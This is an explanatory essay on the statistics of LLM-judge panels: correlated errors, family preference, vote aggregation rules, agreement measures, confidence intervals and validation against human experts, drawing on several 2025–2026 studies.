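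Choosing judges from different developers does little to make their errors independent. In Kohli's main test, the errors of two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for models from different developers. Each of the three pairs with the most correlated errors combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each developer, the seven that remained were equivalent to 1.93 independent judges, compared with 2.09 for an average set of seven.

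That last result fits a larger study by Garg and three co-authors (2025), *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that shared a developer or architecture made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. A panel of the best model from each company may therefore make less varied errors than a panel of mediocre models.

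Researchers can choose judges better by measuring how correlated their errors are. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.161, so together they were equivalent to 1.72 independent judges, while Claude and Gemini were equivalent to 1.25. But this effective number ignores accuracy. A judge that guesses at random would raise it, because its errors are unrelated to those of the other judges, even though such a judge doesn't belong on a panel.

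### The best single judge

In the first row of this table, the judges labelled the sentence pairs described above. In the second, they did the same task with different sentences, and in the third, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses.

| Task | Panel majority | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
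| More plausible hypothesis | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better chatbot answer | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel did about as well as its best member once and worse three times. When judges share errors, the weaker ones can outvote a good judge without adding much new information. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made errors on many of the same items as Claude and GPT-4o, raised the panel's accuracy on the first task by 1.3 points.

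Kohli then tried to improve on a simple majority. The Dawid–Skene method uses the pattern of votes, without the right answers, to estimate how often each judge confuses one label with another. Another method gives more accurate judges more weight, and a third also reduces the weight of judges whose errors overlap. Kohli calculated the weights for these last two from items with known answers, an advantage most researchers wouldn't have.

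On the first task, the three methods scored 70.7%, 72.2% and 72.4%, against 72.0% for a simple majority. Across all four tasks, the first two methods closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated independent panel. Weighting by overlap closed about 21% of the gap on the chatbot answers, but on the hypotheses it scored 86.2%, below the simple majority's 88.7%. Reweighting the votes could not have helped much on the 51 sentence pairs that every judge got wrong.

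These results are compatible with the success of Cohere's panel. Verga and colleagues mainly compared their panel with GPT-4 and reported every small judge separately, so Kohli isn't quite right to explain their success by saying that they compared the panel with the average judge. But the point about averages holds. In the first task, Kohli's nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel beat the average member by 4.5 points but barely beat the best one. Combining the three small judges in the Cohere study also improved their results little, and they already had most of their lead over GPT-4 individually.

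Researchers also rarely know which judge is best. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was the best judge on the first task, where Claude came third, but Claude was best on the second task and at choosing chatbot answers. Using a panel reduces the risk of picking the wrong judge, which is a real benefit, though smaller than the one Condorcet's theorem predicts.

### Without a right answer

The correlations in Kohli's formula are all between errors, so using it requires knowing which verdicts were wrong. Nobody knows this when the verdicts compare explanations, because two teachers can prefer different comments on the library essay without either being wrong.

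The correlation between verdicts is a questionable substitute, though it can be calculated without an answer key. The TELL study's published intervals allow a rough estimate of it. The five judges' 95% intervals average about nine points wide. If the judges' results had varied independently from article to article, the panel's interval would be about four points wide, but it is 7.9. This implies a correlation of about 0.7 between two judges' win rates across the 200 articles. With that correlation, the formula would make the five judges equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges.

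But that isn't their effective number in Kohli's sense. TELL's explanation was presumably better on some articles than on others, and competent judges should agree about which. Two perfect judges would make no errors, yet their verdicts would have a correlation of 1. The correlation of 0.7 reflects both this kind of agreement and shared mistakes, and the win rates don't show how much comes from each.

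A researcher could create known answers by damaging a comment, for example by reversing one of its claims, and asking the judges to choose between the original and the damaged version. Judges that miss the same reversed claims have correlated errors. But this test would measure only their skill at checking facts, and two judges might err independently on facts while sharing a taste for polished prose. A researcher could also treat a group of people's verdicts as the right answer, as Kohli did with the 100 labels.

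### Eight reviewers of scientific papers

Conference reviews are much more like expert comments than labels for sentence pairs are. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026), Mueller, Yuxiang Wei and others had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025, and compared the models' scores with those of the human reviewers.

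Individually, the models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, but all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers', and the eight reviews combined missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.

The figure of 2.4 to 3.0 is close to Kohli's 2.18 but is in different units. Kohli counted hypothetical independent judges as good as the real ones, whereas Mueller's team counted human reviewers, who also share some errors. Both used human judgment as the standard. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the models get no credit in the count of missed weaknesses for concerns that only they raised. Some of those may have been good points.

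Mueller's team tried six remedies, including using a more varied set of models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored the reviewers' independence and improved the panel's scores.

Newsroom America reports that the models' ratings moved closer together after they read one another's reviews, but not closer to the human ratings. The team also had nine models decide whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they had read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they had read human ones. These results are a good reason for judges on a panel to work separately, as TELL's did.

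### What averaging leaves in place

Correlation captures only part of what judges can have in common. It measures whether they are unusually wrong on the same documents, so a bias that is equally strong on every document doesn't affect it. If b is the judges' average bias and n is their effective number, the panel's expected squared error on a document is:

b² + σ² ÷ n

Suppose the judges favour machine-written text by 15 points on average, and each also has a random error of 20 points. A single judge's typical error is √(15² + 20²) = 25 points. A panel of nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones has a typical error of about 20 points. Even with unlimited fully independent judges, the error would not fall below 15 points.

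A panel therefore reduces bias only if some judges are biased in the opposite direction, which is more likely for bias about length than for the preference for machine-written text.

### Relatives on the panel

A preference for text from related models is easier to deal with, because researchers can put fewer related models on the panel. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured this preference in four families of open-weight (downloadable) models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family's judge compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, on 194 requests. No judge assessed text it had written. If a judge's verdict changed with the order, the team counted a tie.

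A judge may support its own family more often than other families because it is biased or because its family's answers are better. The obvious measure of bias, the difference between the two rates of support, does not separate these causes. This difference was 16 points for the Qwen judge and close to zero for the Yi judge, but Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so any fair judge would have favoured Qwen's. The difference had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of a family's answers, as estimated from the whole panel's verdicts.

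Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. For each model family, they compared the related judge's support for that family's answers with the average support from the other three judges.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from the related judge | Average support from the other judges | Family preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
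| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

(The last row doesn't quite add up because of rounding.) The preference averaged 6.7 points across the four families. It didn't shrink when the team adjusted for answer length, or for human verdicts on a smaller set of answers. Familiar wording may account for much of it. Judges could more easily predict text from models in their own family, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove familiar wording is the cause.

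These results need not contradict Kohli's finding that errors are only slightly more similar among models from the same developer than among models from different developers, because the two studies measured different things. Kohli examined whether two judges are wrong about the same items, while Awuni and colleagues examined which models' answers benefit from a particular judge's presence. A panel with one judge from each of five developers can keep one family's preference from dominating the result, even if the judges still share most of their mistakes.

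The choice of judges can also change which candidate wins. When one judge on the panel was related to a candidate, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel of all four families. Awuni and colleagues advise researchers not to let a family that supplies candidates dominate the panel. They also recommend reporting how the result changes with different judges, recording how predictable each text is to each judge, and showing each pair in both orders. To measure family preference itself, researchers should compare different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers. The study used only non-proprietary models from 2024, so the size of the effect may be different for current judges.

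### TELL's relatives

OpenAI made TELL's base model and the two models that wrote training examples for it, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Creo and Ranganath describe their panel as five model families, but two of the judges, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS 120B, are also OpenAI models.

| Judges | Individual win rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-OSS 120B) | 78.3%, 74.1% | 76.2% |
| Others (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3 Super) | 75.3%, 67.5%, 66.3% | 69.7% |

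The 6.5-point gap is in the direction that family preference would produce, and it is close to the average that Awuni and colleagues found. The highest win rate also came from GPT-5.4-mini, which, judging by its name, is a smaller relative of a model that wrote some of TELL's training examples.

With only five judges, though, a gap like this could easily be a coincidence. Five judges form ten pairs, and one of the other nine, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, produces an even larger gap. DeepSeek's judge also gave TELL a higher win rate than TELL's own base model did.

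TELL's style comes partly from outside OpenAI, since Grok 4.1 Fast, an xAI model, rated its explanations during training. Because GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model, had rewritten the expert comments, the wording of all six candidates may have resembled an OpenAI judge's own, which would have made any preference for its own model family harder to detect.

TELL's explanations were also compared only with comments written by people, not with those of a second model. The same gap would therefore appear if the two OpenAI judges favour machine-written or longer explanations more than the other three judges do, even without any preference for a related model. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, by contrast, every judge divided its support among the same four model families, so a judge couldn't favour all of them at once.

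Whatever caused the gap, it has a limited effect on TELL's headline win rate. Leaving out both OpenAI judges lowers that rate from 72.3% to 69.7%, and counting them as a single judge lowers it to 71.3%.

To test whether the OpenAI judges favour TELL because it is related to them, researchers could add explanations from a similar detector built on one of Google's Gemma models, for example, and trained without OpenAI's help. If the judges favoured that system over the experts by the same extra 6.5 points, they would be favouring machine-written explanations in general. If only TELL got the extra points, a preference for related models would be the likelier cause.

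## Averaging the verdicts and reporting disagreement

Leaving out the two OpenAI judges changed TELL's win rate by less than three points. Combining the same verdicts under a different rule can change it much more.

### Four rules for the same votes

Suppose five judges compare a model's comment with a teacher's on each of five essays, voting M for the model or T for the teacher.

| Essay | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Votes for the model |
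|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | M | M | M | M | 5 |
| 2 | M | M | M | M | T | 4 |
| 3 | M | M | M | T | T | 3 |
| 4 | M | M | M | T | T | 3 |
| 5 | T | T | T | T | T | 0 |
| **Model's win rate** | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 20% | |

The panel win rate, the mean of the five judges' rates, is 60%. Under a majority vote, the model wins the first four essays, or 80%. If it needs every vote, it wins only the first, or 20%. Under a minority veto where two votes for the teacher are enough to block the model, it wins essays 1 and 2, or 40%.

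The mean of the verdicts is the chance that a randomly chosen judge prefers the model's explanation to the expert's comment on a randomly chosen essay. A majority vote counts a 3–2 split the same as a 5–0 one, so it usually moves the result further from 50%, as in Condorcet's jury theorem.

The other two rules also change what counts as an even result. If the comments were equally good and the judges voted at random, the model would win all five votes only 3% of the time and survive a two-vote veto 19% of the time. A 40% win rate under the veto is therefore a good result for the model, even though it is below 50%.

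Vetoes and unanimity suit deciding whether to accept a piece of work, which is a different task from comparing explanations. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, had panels of one to six models check 492 database queries and accepted a query only if every judge called it correct. Some single judges passed nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five passed far fewer wrong queries but rejected more of the correct ones. Ullah and Serwadda didn't test a majority vote on the same queries.

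In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared a veto with a majority vote. Fourteen models judged whether feedback on students' faulty Python programs was valid. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, while a veto by any four judges caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The team also used each rule to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The largest error for any model was 4.8 points with the majority vote and 2.8 points with the veto.

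The team had repaired the data behind those figures. Before the repairs, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable, and the majority rule needed eight actual votes for "valid", so its largest error was 14.8 points. The repairs made little difference to the veto. But the team needed human labels to find that four votes worked best, and a study that uses LLM judges because experts are scarce may not have such labels.

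A comparison with an expert has no default winner, so a veto against the model deliberately puts the burden of proof on the model. That could be reasonable if researchers know that their judges favour machine prose. They would have to fix the threshold before seeing the votes, since otherwise they could choose one that gives almost any result between 20% and 80% in the example above.

For a win rate, the mean is the best default because it keeps the size of each split, but one extreme judge can move it. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, uses the median of three judges for this reason, and found that switching to the mean would change two of its main scores by about 0.04 on average. TELL's median win rate is 74.1%, close to its mean of 72.3%.

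*Silent Arbitration* (2026) relies on one judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, instead of combining the verdicts of all five. DeepSeek-v3.2 agreed with the majority of the other four on 84% of a sample, and the paper uses those four to check how much its findings depend on the choice of judge. Using one judge keeps the labels consistent, but the judge that agrees most with the others may not be the most accurate.

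### Four judges of photo critiques

The photo-critique study shows how uninformative a mean can be. For each of six models, Ghiasvand and colleagues took 100 posts and paired the model's critique with one by a Reddit user. Four judges saw the photograph, the post and the two critiques, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the critique that would be more useful to the photographer. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the model's critique. Ties don't count as wins.

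| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73 | 39 | 11 | 11 | 33.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 81 | 38 | 12 | 9 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 95 | 78 | 73 | 52 | 74.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91 | 84 | 79 | 67 | 80.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 84 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 85 | 94.2 |

For Qwen2-VL-7B, the mean of 33.5% describes none of the judges well. Gemini and Claude almost always preferred the human critique, each choosing the model's on only 11 of the 100 posts, while another judge usually preferred the model's. A majority vote would give a lower figure. Any three of the four votes must include Gemini's or Claude's, so the model can have won a three-vote majority on at most 22 posts.

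All four judges ranked the four larger models above both small ones, and ranked the critiques by Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 above the human ones. They disagreed about where the human critiques belonged in the ranking. A researcher who used only GPT-4o as a judge would conclude that a small downloadable model gives photographers better advice than people do, while one who used only Claude would conclude the opposite.

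The team then asked the same judges to rate, from 1 to 5, how similar in substance the two critiques in each pair were. Any two judges were within a point of each other on 98% of pairs. Most ratings were near 2, which makes such agreement likely, but the judges' ratings also had an average rank correlation of 0.86. Ghiasvand and colleagues conclude that the judges read the critiques the same way but value them differently.

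Some judges may reward thoroughness, while others may treat it as padding. The models mentioned composition in more than 97% of their critiques, compared with 48% for people, and also covered most other topics far more often. When the team read the critiques, it found that the small models tended to work through a fixed list of topics and stay positive, while the larger ones answered the photographer's question and named the fault. That may be why all the judges ranked the larger models first.

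Ghiasvand and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favours the small models because developers have trained many open vision models on its output, but they didn't test this. No person chose the more useful critique either, so we can't tell from the study which judge was right.

Length also affected the results. In the main comparison, the team asked the models for 50 to 150 words, and the models wrote two to three times as much as people, whose critiques averaged 54 words. The team then repeated the comparison with a limit of 30 to 60 words. The percentages below are averages over the six models.

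| Judge | Chose the model, 50–150 words | Chose the model, 30–60 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.2% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.3% | 41.5% |

The team reports drops of 6 to 19 points, although the averages of its published percentages fall by about 7 to 18. The shorter limit turned Claude's slight overall preference for the models into a preference for people. Gemini, however, chose the two small models slightly more often when they wrote less. All four judges agreed on 50.0% of pairs under the longer limit and 55.2% under the shorter one.

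### Different rates and different pairs

Two judges can disagree about how often the model wins or about which comparisons it wins. Suppose that, out of 100 essays, one judge prefers the model on essays 1 to 50 and another on essays 51 to 100. A table of win rates would show 50% for both, even though they disagree on every essay. A third judge who prefers the model on essays 1 to 80 would give it a win rate 30 points higher than the first judge does, but would agree with the first judge on 70 essays.

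In the photo-critique study, GPT-4o and Claude agreed on 52.4% of pairs. The win rates they gave each model differed so much that they could have agreed on at most about 58%. Random votes at those rates would have agreed on about 54%, so there is no sign that they agreed about particular photographs more than chance would predict. Gemini and Claude agreed on 85.8% of pairs, compared with about 72% for random votes at their rates, so they evidently responded to some of the same strengths and weaknesses.

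A difference in rates often means that one judge is stricter. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) had three models check individual statements in answers about office documents, and traced much of the models' disagreement to consistent differences in strictness. If judges differ only in strictness, adjusting for each one's average will remove the disagreement, but it won't help if they disagree about particular pairs.

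*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) separates the two with a statistical model. Leaving out its terms for changes to the prompt, the model is:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a × q + b + noise

Here *p* is the probability that a judge picks a given candidate, and *q* is how strongly the panel prefers that candidate in this pair. The judge's overall lean is *b*, and *a* measures how closely the judge follows the panel's preference. A judge with a large *b* and a normal *a* favors one side but otherwise follows the panel. If *a* is close to zero, the judge's verdicts have little to do with the panel's preference. But *q* measures only that shared preference, so a judge who correctly disagrees with everyone else will also look unreliable.

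### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of comparisons on which two judges give the same verdict. For a panel, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) averages this over every pair of judges. Raw agreement is easy to understand, but it is high whenever one side usually wins. If two judges each pick the model's explanation at random 90% of the time, they both pick it in 81% of comparisons and both reject it in 1%, so they agree in 82%.

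Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the two random judges, kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or zero. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compares people's and models' preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. It gives kappa for all 28 pairs of its eight judges, as well as Fleiss' kappa, a single figure for the whole panel.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) shows why raw agreement needs correcting for chance. Six judges assessed how well AI agents used software tools. When the judges had the correct answer, they agreed 79.1% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.419. Without it, agreement rose to 92.6%, but kappa rose only to 0.559. By rough calculation, the agreement expected by chance rose from 64% to 83%. The benchmark's developers attribute the higher agreement to a prompt that made the judges give much the same verdict in every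 case.

When a model nearly always wins, kappa can be low even if the judges agree on most pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls a judge reliable if it agrees with human annotators more than 80% of the time and has a kappa above 0.6. If judge and annotator each pick the model 95% of the time, they need to agree on more than 96% of pairs to reach that kappa. A low kappa may then mean only that the model rarely lost, so it makes sense to report raw agreement as well.

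Pooling models of different quality can also inflate kappa. Across all six models in the photo-critique study, the published percentages imply a kappa of about 0.72 between Gemini and Claude. Much of this comes from both judges rating the small models below people and the best models above them. Calculating chance agreement separately for each model lowers kappa to about 0.49. The lower figure is more relevant to whether the judges would pick the same critique of a given photograph.

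Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It works with any number of judges, even if some verdicts are missing, and can treat a near miss as less serious than a wide one:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Two people rated the similarity of 150 of the photo-critique pairs on the same scale as the judges. They gave the same rating 31.8% of the time and were within a point of each other 73.6% of the time. Their alpha was 0.43. An alpha like this doesn't necessarily mean the raters were careless, since people who know photography may well disagree about whether two critiques make the same point.

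For rankings, researchers can use Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. If k judges rank n items, they add up each item's ranks and calculate S, the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average:

W = 12 × S ÷ (k² × (n³ − n))

In the photo-critique study, the four judges' win rates put the six models in nearly the same order. The models' rank totals are 4.5, 7.5, 13, 15, 22 and 22, with an average of 14, so S is 262.5 and W is 3,150 ÷ 3,360, or 0.94. W is this high even though the judges' win rates for Qwen2-VL-7B range from 11% to 73%.

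*Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests models on magistrates' legal tasks, reports a W of 0.984 for four judges and takes it as a sign that they were responding to real differences in quality. That may be true of the ranking, but a shared bias could also produce a high W. Judges who agree almost perfectly on the order of the models can still disagree about whether any model beats an expert.

High agreement isn't evidence that the judges are right, and repeated votes add little information. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) estimates that 16 votes on the outcome of an A/B test carried about as much information as two independent votes. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) suggests sending the cases that divide the panel to a person, but leaves this for future testing. This would be a sensible use of a few hours of an expert's time, as long as the expert also checks some unanimous verdicts.

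### TELL's interval and significance tests

The width of a confidence interval depends on what researchers count as one observation. The TELL study made 5,000 comparisons, one for each combination of 200 articles, five experts and five judges. If the comparisons were independent, the usual formula would give a margin of 1.96 × √(0.723 × 0.277 ÷ 5,000), or about 1.2 percentage points either way. But all 25 comparisons on an article involve the same TELL explanation, so a poor explanation may lose most of them.

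Creo and Ranganath therefore treated the article as the unit. They used the bootstrap to calculate their interval, resampling articles together with their panel figures, so an article's 25 comparisons were always included or left out together. This gave a margin of about four points. By that measure, the 5,000 comparisons provided about as much information as 500 independent ones.

They also used a sign-flip test to check whether the panel win rate could be above 50% by chance. The test subtracts 50 from each article's panel figure, so the margin is positive where TELL scored above 50% and negative where it scored below. If TELL had no advantage, a margin of +20 would be as likely as one of −20. The test therefore flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average margin is at least as large as the real one.

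Suppose there are only four articles, with margins of +30, +20, +10 and −10, which add up to 50. Three of the 16 ways to assign the signs give a total of 50 or more, so the p-value is 3 ÷ 16, or 0.19, and four articles like these are weak evidence. For TELL's 200 articles, with an average margin of 22.3, the p-value was below 0.0001. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the margins with their ranks by size so that a few extreme articles matter less, gave the same result.

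Creo and Ranganath also tested each of the five judges separately, which makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. The Holm correction accounts for this. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the first by five, the second by four and so on, and then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. For example, p-values of 0.004, 0.010, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.040 become 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06. All five were below 0.05 before the correction, but only the first two are afterwards. For TELL the correction made no practical difference, because every judge's p-value was below 0.0001.

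These tests rule out luck in the choice of articles as an explanation for TELL's lead, but not a bias that the judges share.

### Counting the judges as a sample

TELL's interval doesn't cover the choice of judges, but a rough calculation can allow for it.

The five judges' win rates have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so their mean has a standard error of 5.2/√5, or 2.3 points. The sample of articles contributes a standard error of 2.0 points. The combined standard error is √(2.3² + 2.0²), or about 3.1 points, which widens the interval from 68% to 76%, based on article sampling alone, to roughly 66% to 78%.

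The calculation is crude in several ways. Some of the difference between the judges' rates is due to chance, and the calculation counts that part twice, which makes the interval too wide. However, five judges are too few for the usual multiplier of 1.96, and a proper allowance for this would widen the interval further. Creo and Ranganath also didn't draw the judges at random from a larger group. The five experts are a sample too, but including the uncertainty they add would require a win rate against each one.

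Even so, the wider interval is well above 50%. For Qwen2-VL-7B in the photo-critique study, the mean is 33.5%, and the differences between the judges alone give it a range of about 5% to 62%. Because that range includes 50%, the four judges' verdicts don't show whether the model beats people.

Ignoring differences in judges' reliability becomes a bigger problem as a study adds comparisons. In simulations, *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) compared a standard model that treats all judges as equally reliable with one that estimates each judge's reliability. The standard model's 95% intervals contained the true score less than 95% of the time, and more comparisons made this worse because the intervals shrank around a biased estimate.

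### Rotating the judges

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, worked out how much of the uncertainty in a score comes from the judges and how to reduce it cheaply. They treat each mark that a judge gives an answer as a sum:

mark = model's average with the whole panel + question effect + answer effect + judge's offset + noise

The question effect is there because some questions are harder than others, and the answer effect because a model writes a different answer each time. A judge's offset is how far that judge's marks are, on average, above or below the panel's. If a study uses n questions, m answers to each question and K judges from a panel of P, the variance of the final score is:

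Q ÷ n + A ÷ (n × m) + R ÷ (n × m × K) + (J ÷ K) × (P − K) ÷ (P − 1)

Q, A, R and J are the variances of the question effect, the answer effect, the noise and the judges' offsets. The last term doesn't contain n, so adding questions can't reduce it. It is zero when the study uses the whole panel.

The team estimated these variances with five models that both answered and judged. The judges marked answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions out of 10, and GPT-5.2's answers had Q = 0.634, A = 0.076, R = 0.564 and J = 0.339. With one answer per question and one judge, Q, A and R are divided by the 80 questions and together add 0.016 to the total variance, while J adds 0.339, over 95% of the total. Doubling the number of questions would lower the total only from 0.355 to 0.347.

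Using every judge on every answer removes the judge term but multiplies the number of calls. Zhu and colleagues instead propose rotating the judges, so that the first judge marks the first answer, the second marks the second, and so on, starting again after the last judge. Every judge marks the same number of answers, so the offsets cancel out. The table compares ways of using five calls per question on MT-Bench. The variances are for Llama 3.3 70B and leave out the question term, which is the same for every method. The last column shows how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice.

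| Use of five calls per question | Variance | Different top model |
|---|---|---|
| One judge marks five answers | – | 51% |
| A randomly chosen judge marks each of five answers | 0.0047 | 33% |
| All five judges mark the same answer | 0.0058 | 27% |
| Each judge marks a different answer | 0.0034 | 20% |

On a second test, with simulated mental-health conversations, a single judge picked a different top model from the full panel 20% of the time, while all three ways of using several judges matched the panel every time. The judges' offsets changed between the two tests. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on the conversations, so researchers can't measure a judge's offset on one test and subtract it on all others.

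TELL's comparison could also have used rotation. Each of the five judges would have ranked the candidates for 40 of the 200 articles, in random order of subject, which takes 200 calls instead of 1,000. The separate judges' intervals suggest that the margin of error would have grown only from about 4 points to 4.5, because the judges' results vary together from article to article. Alternatively, Creo and Ranganath could have kept the 1,000 calls and tested five TELL explanations of each article, one per judge.

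With 200 calls, no two judges see the same article, so nobody can calculate how often they agree. Having all the judges rank a few dozen of the same articles would solve this. Zhu and colleagues tested rotation only on numerical marks, not on rankings or win rates. Rotation also cancels only the differences between judges, not a bias they share.

### What a results table should report

A reader should be able to see from the results whether a panel win rate of 70% comes from five judges near 70% or from judges at 95% and 45%. A useful table would include:

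- Each judge's wins, losses and ties for each model, along with any missing verdicts.
- The rule that turned the votes into a panel result, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing them.
- How the votes split. "All five judges preferred the model on 40% of pairs, and the panel divided 3–2 on 25%" is easier to interpret than a kappa.
- Raw agreement together with kappa or alpha, calculated separately for each model.
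- An interval that treats the document as the unit, and preferably a second one that allows for the choice of judges. If researchers use human labels to correct the judges' errors, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds that the interval should also reflect the limited number of labels.
- The panel result with each judge left out in turn. TELL's win rate stays between 70.8% and 73.8%, whereas Qwen2-VL-7B's ranges from 20% without GPT-4o to 41% without Gemini or Claude.

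## Checking the judges against human experts

Even a complete table of the judges' verdicts measures only what language models prefer. Suppose teachers would choose the model's comment on 50 out of 100 essays, while five LLM judges choose it on all 100. The judges agree with one another on every essay but with the teachers on only half, the rate expected from tossing a coin.

To find out whether model judges agree with people, researchers have to ask people to judge some of the same pairs, with the same source text, the same question, and the authors hidden. Ghiasvand and colleagues asked people how similar two photo critiques were, but not which was more useful, and the TELL study had no human judges.

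Experts should judge a random sample of the comparisons, including some on which the panel was unanimous, since a bias shared by all the judges is most likely to show up there. At least two experts should judge each comparison, so that their agreement with each other can serve as a baseline. If a judge agrees with an expert 65% of the time, that is poor when experts agree with each other 90% of the time, but about as good as can be expected when they agree 60% of the time.

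### Literature reviews by people and machines

*LitReview Arena* applies this kind of test to literature reviews, comparing human drafts with drafts by nine AI systems on topics taken from highly cited surveys of AI research. The experts were 105 people who had written AI papers, matched by questionnaire to topics they knew. Each expert saw two drafts side by side, without names and in random order, and could look up the citations before deciding.

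For each pair, the experts judged which draft covered the literature more completely, supported its claims better, organised earlier work more clearly and suggested better directions for research. They also judged overall utility, meaning which draft a researcher would prefer as a starting point. For each question they could answer A, B, a tie or "both bad". In 904 of about 3,000 judgments, an expert chose between a human draft and a machine's on overall utility, and they preferred the machine's draft in 208 of these (23.0%).

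The blinding may have been imperfect, because an expert in the field could have recognised a human draft if it came from one of the well-known surveys that supplied the topics. The systems date from 2025, so the result doesn't show how current models would do.

The team converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system that chess uses to rank players. In the original version, everyone starts with the same number of points, here 1,500, and the winner of each match takes points from the loser, more of them if the win was unexpected. *LitReview Arena* combines this with the Bradley–Terry model, which looks for the ratings that best explain all the results together. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If A is d points above B, then:

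A's expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

For the comparison with LLM judges, the team gave 500 of the pairs to Qwen3-235B, a model from Alibaba, with the same five questions and a short prompt. The table shows the ratings for overall utility.

| Author of the draft | Experts' rating | Experts' rank | Judge's rating | Judge's rank |
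|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,669 | 1 | 310 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,449 | 2 | 2,490 | 1 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1,286 | 3 | 2,096 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,136 | 4 | 1,068 | 4 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1,117 | 5 | 1,370 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 | 6 | 761 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 836 | 7 | 923 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 799 | 8 | 521 | 7 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 9 | 251 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 10 | 165 | 10 |

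The experts' ratings imply that GPT-5.2 would beat a human draft about 22% of the time. The judge's ratings imply that a human draft would beat GPT-5.2 about once in 280,000 comparisons, a rate that can't be estimated from 500 pairs. When one side almost never loses, its rating can keep rising with little to limit it, so the exact size of the judge's 2,180-point gap means very little. The direction of the disagreement is still clear enough, because the experts ranked the human drafts first and the judge ranked them eighth out of ten.

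When the human drafts are left out, the judge's ranking of the nine AI systems closely matches the experts', with a rank correlation of 0.97. With the human drafts included, the ratings in the table give a correlation of about 0.64. The developers report an even lower figure, 0.467, perhaps because they calculated the experts' ranking from the 500 sampled pairs alone. Qwen3-235B seems to have judged machine-written reviews well but been terrible at telling whether a machine's review was better than a person's.

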